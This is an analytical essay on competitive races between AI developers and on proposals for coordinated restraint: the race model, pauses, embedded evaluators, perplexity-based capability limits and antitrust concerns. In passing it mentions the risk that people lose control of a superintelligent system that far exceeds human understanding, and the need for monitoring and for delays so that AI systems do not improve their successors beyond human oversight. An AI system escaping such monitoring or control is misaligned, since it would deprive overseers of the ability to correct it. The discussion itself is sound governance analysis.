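*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much effort to spend on safety. Precautions slow a team down but make its AI less likely to cause a disaster if that team wins.

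In the two-team case, each team knows the other's ability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI is safe if it wins. One team has a lead of Δ (delta), measured on the same scale as s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and the other team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

If the leader chooses safety level s, the team behind can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to that team. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The team behind will accept second place only if s × (1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader will lose the race if it sets s above Δ/e.

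| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

So a leader can take every precaution if it has a comfortable lead over a friendly rival, but almost none if it is narrowly ahead of an enemy. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that additional teams can increase the danger, and that teams behave less safely when they know more about each other's capabilities. A first release gives rivals that knowledge. Google's reported decision to "recalibrate" its acceptable level of risk after ChatGPT came out is roughly what one would expect from the model.

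Unlike these teams, real companies release many products rather than racing for a single prize, can lose customers by being careless, and can make agreements. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why competition weakens caution than for predicting by how much.

### Whether a careful developer should hold back alone

People who work at careful AI companies often reply that if their company alone held back, careless ones would gain influence. In the LessWrong debate, another commenter objected that developers think their own work makes a good outcome more likely, and don't justify it by saying it adds only a little risk.

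Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was meant to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety techniques and practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. This is his own account, with no independent measure of the effect. He also admits that a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, but speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

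In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the recruitment effect is real but thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low. If he is right, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the safety practices it gets them to adopt won't be good enough when they reach it. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can set a good example without being first. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether even careful development of superintelligence can be safe.

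Defence is another reason to keep going. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to protect against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

These arguments support staying in the market, but not lowering safeguards to a rival's level. In the example about health advice, B's safeguards keep the total at 105 injured people a month. The total would rise to 150 if B left the market and all its users moved to A, or if B stayed but copied A's safeguards. B does some good by competing with A only while it remains the more careful of the two.

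### Promises that depend on others

A developer that doesn't want to hold back alone can promise to do so if its rivals do too. Whether this works depends on what each of them would gain by breaking the promise. According to the LessWrong post, if a project had an 80% chance of killing everyone, its developers would probably not want to go ahead, even if nobody else had agreed to stop. They might still go ahead if they expected someone else to do so anyway. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which everyone prefers to cooperate as long as the others will. It may therefore be enough for developers to reassure each other.

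If a developer would profit by lowering its safeguards whatever its rivals did, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance that they will keep theirs isn't enough to stop it. It would need to face a penalty or expect its rivals to retaliate. Developers also disagree about how dangerous AI is, so one may want only reassurance that the others will keep their safeguards, while another may want a chance to get ahead.

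OpenAI made its costly pause without knowing what its rivals were doing, and Anthropic has also held back alone. Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) for its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time, but Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

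These decisions show that companies will sometimes make sacrifices without an agreement, but companies may do less alone than under a common rule. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help improve future ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait.

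An agreement can reduce the risk of accidents even if some developers don't join. Suppose again that ten developers each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If five join an agreement and cut their own risk to 0.1%, that chance falls to 5.4%. But if each developer ran an 80% risk, the five outside the agreement would make a catastrophe almost certain by themselves. A partial agreement also helps less against misusers, who can switch to a developer that hasn't joined.

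Developers also need a way to tell whether others are keeping their promises. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for others to do the same, and has since begun working with some.

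Sam Altman of OpenAI then said that his company also intended to place outside evaluators in its development teams, as InfoCom reported. Restraint was spreading by example, as Amodei had hoped. An evaluator inside a company can see safeguards and unreleased models that a competitor can't, which would fill many of the information gaps that make competitor clauses unreliable. Companies could still limit what evaluators see or publish unless a law gave them independent rights.

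### From voluntary promises to law

On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements. Companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, not only before selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and evaluators would work inside companies. The 60-to-90-day wait would keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow. The government could block a company from training or deploying a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

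Amodei argued that a single company could endanger the public by breaking a voluntary promise. This applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement he nevertheless welcomed. A law would also change the prisoner's dilemma, since a company that lowered its safeguards could lose the right to sell its model. He would let states make stricter rules than the federal ones, and companies that followed the federal rules could still be liable for harm.

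The law could not bind companies in China in the same way. Amodei therefore wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop people there from using data centres remotely, and act against distillation. He argues that a larger American lead would give American companies room to be more careful, and the race model implies the same. President Trump cites the same race to argue against strict rules, which he says would let China catch up. In the model, a lead allows a company to be cautious but doesn't ensure that it will be, so the argument for export controls depends on some other rule that makes companies use the extra time for safety.

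Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. He calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would remove the question of whether one developer may follow another's release, but only where governments could enforce it.

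Two narrower bills were before Congress or in preparation. According to InfoCom, the FRONTIER Act would require independent evaluators to test new models, and a bill by senators from both parties would let the commerce secretary test them before release. Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled. He wrote that this could change when Democrats took control of Congress in January, though the White House might still resist.

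### A common limit on capability

OpenAI has proposed limits that developers would adopt together. In September, its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote on OpenAI's website that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he also called for broader intervention. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

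In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki suggested how to measure such a limit. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. If it assigned the actual next token a probability of q, its error on that token is −log(q). Log-perplexity is the average of these errors, so a lower score means better predictions. Developers would agree on a limit, based on this score and other measurements, that no model may pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

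OpenAI published its models' scores on a fixed sample of company code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models with scores below 0.80 made sharp gains in hacking and mathematics, and at around 0.76 they began to consistently solve long-standing mathematical problems. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model typically gives the right token a probability of 37% at a score of 0.99 and 47% at 0.76. Small changes in the score can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do.

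A limit on perplexity alone would be easy to evade because perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and later stages of training, so the "other measurements" would matter at least as much as perplexity.

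Companies would also have to agree on how to calculate the score, since they divide text into different tokens and train on different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this problem, and that Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date. These objections are serious but don't rule out the idea. An outside body could test every model on the same secret text, adjust for the different tokens, and combine the result with tests of dangerous skills.

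Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. In the race model, such information makes teams less careful. But the model assumes that teams can't make binding agreements. Real developers might agree on a common limit, and to do so they would need to know roughly where everyone stands. Publishing the scores is much easier to justify if an agreement follows.

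Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's proposals. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and raise the limit as confidence in safety techniques grows. As InfoCom explains, they think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded human understanding. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models.

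### Whether common rules protect the leaders

Competitors that agree to slow down may break American antitrust law, because an agreement to delay products can look like an agreement to restrict production. Amodei asked the government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety. Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy work, thought the companies didn't need one. He said OpenAI had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework, but gave no details.

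Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust protection companies need. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

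Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, suspects that the leading laboratories could use calls for stricter safety to protect their lead, because they would set the rules for everyone else. The worry is reasonable for expensive requirements such as audits and isolated computing clusters, which a company with billions in revenue can afford far more easily than a start-up can. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the most expensive rules only to the most capable models, and by having someone other than the leading companies write them.

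A limit on capability would have nearly the opposite effect. It would stop the leaders first, while companies behind them could keep improving until they reached it. It would therefore be a poor way to protect a lead, at least if the leaders couldn't decide when to lift it. But it could also bring many developers to the same level, and if the race model is right, they would have the least room for caution once the limit was lifted.
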